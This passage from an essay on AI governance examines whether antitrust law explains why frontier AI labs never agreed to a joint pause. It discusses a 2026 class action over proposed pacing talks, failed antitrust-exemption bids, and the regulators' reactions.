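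The complaint relies on public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. According to Stan, it treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. It also presents his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait as proof of intent. A lab that asks whether a pact is legal can therefore create evidence against itself.

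Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs neither allege that the safety concerns are fake nor object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that it was dangerous to leave AI safety to private agreements between powerful companies.

An obvious weakness of the case is that the public replies set no limit on anyone's pace. The companies can argue that four executives who favour caution have not necessarily made a deal. Labs that had signed a precise, enforceable pause could not have made that argument.

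### Where the dispute stood in December

Before Amodei's essay, senators had tried to use the annual defence bill to give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But in September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

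Some outside critics thought the companies did not need an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a way to hold safety talks without an exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, was less hostile to the companies but also thought they had more room to work together than the debate suggested. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* described several existing routes that offer different degrees of legal protection.

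Official guidance was moving slowly. The Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors on 23 February, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, welcomed as timely. Several other submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI labs. On 17 November most experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, but many still wanted guidance from the agencies, which suggests that the government had not yet settled the question.

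By early December *Buist* was less than three months old, and antitrust class actions usually take years. The talks between the labs do not appear to have produced a joint limit on pace. At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described steps Anthropic had taken by itself and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. Both approaches avoid the legal risk of a private agreement, since a company can restrain itself without one and can safely obey a law that restrains everyone.

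### A cause or a later justification

If antitrust law had been the main obstacle to an agreement before 2023, the labs would probably have made more use of what it allowed. They could have tested one another's released models, written detailed standards through a recognised organisation, or lobbied together for a law requiring every lab to take the same precautions. Joint lobbying would have required no antitrust waiver, because American courts have protected it since 1961, even when the companies want a law that would reduce competition.

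Some later statements by lab leaders also weaken the antitrust explanation. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. The models of 2021 were weaker still. If he held this view at the time, he would not have wanted a pause even if it had been clearly legal. This recollection may be convenient, since it would also excuse Anthropic for not slowing down earlier.

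Legal risk does not always stop a lab that wants to talk to its competitors. Altman did not wait for an exemption, and OpenAI had been working with two of its largest competitors for weeks before it had any assurance from the government. It could do this partly because talking about safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing to limit development, so the episode does not show that OpenAI would have signed a pause.

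Antitrust law probably mattered most at Google, which had paid to settle claims over an earlier agreement with competitors and was fighting several competition cases. It would have mattered much less to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2021, when both were small and had few customers who could claim damages. Those two could have agreed on shared tests at little legal risk, and there is no sign that legal advice stopped them.

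A joint pause was different, because any competent lawyer would have warned against it in 2021, and that warning might have been enough to end the discussion. But the labs are not known to have drafted a pause agreement that their lawyers could have rejected. In 2026 they did have a proposal, and they faced a lawsuit within a week.
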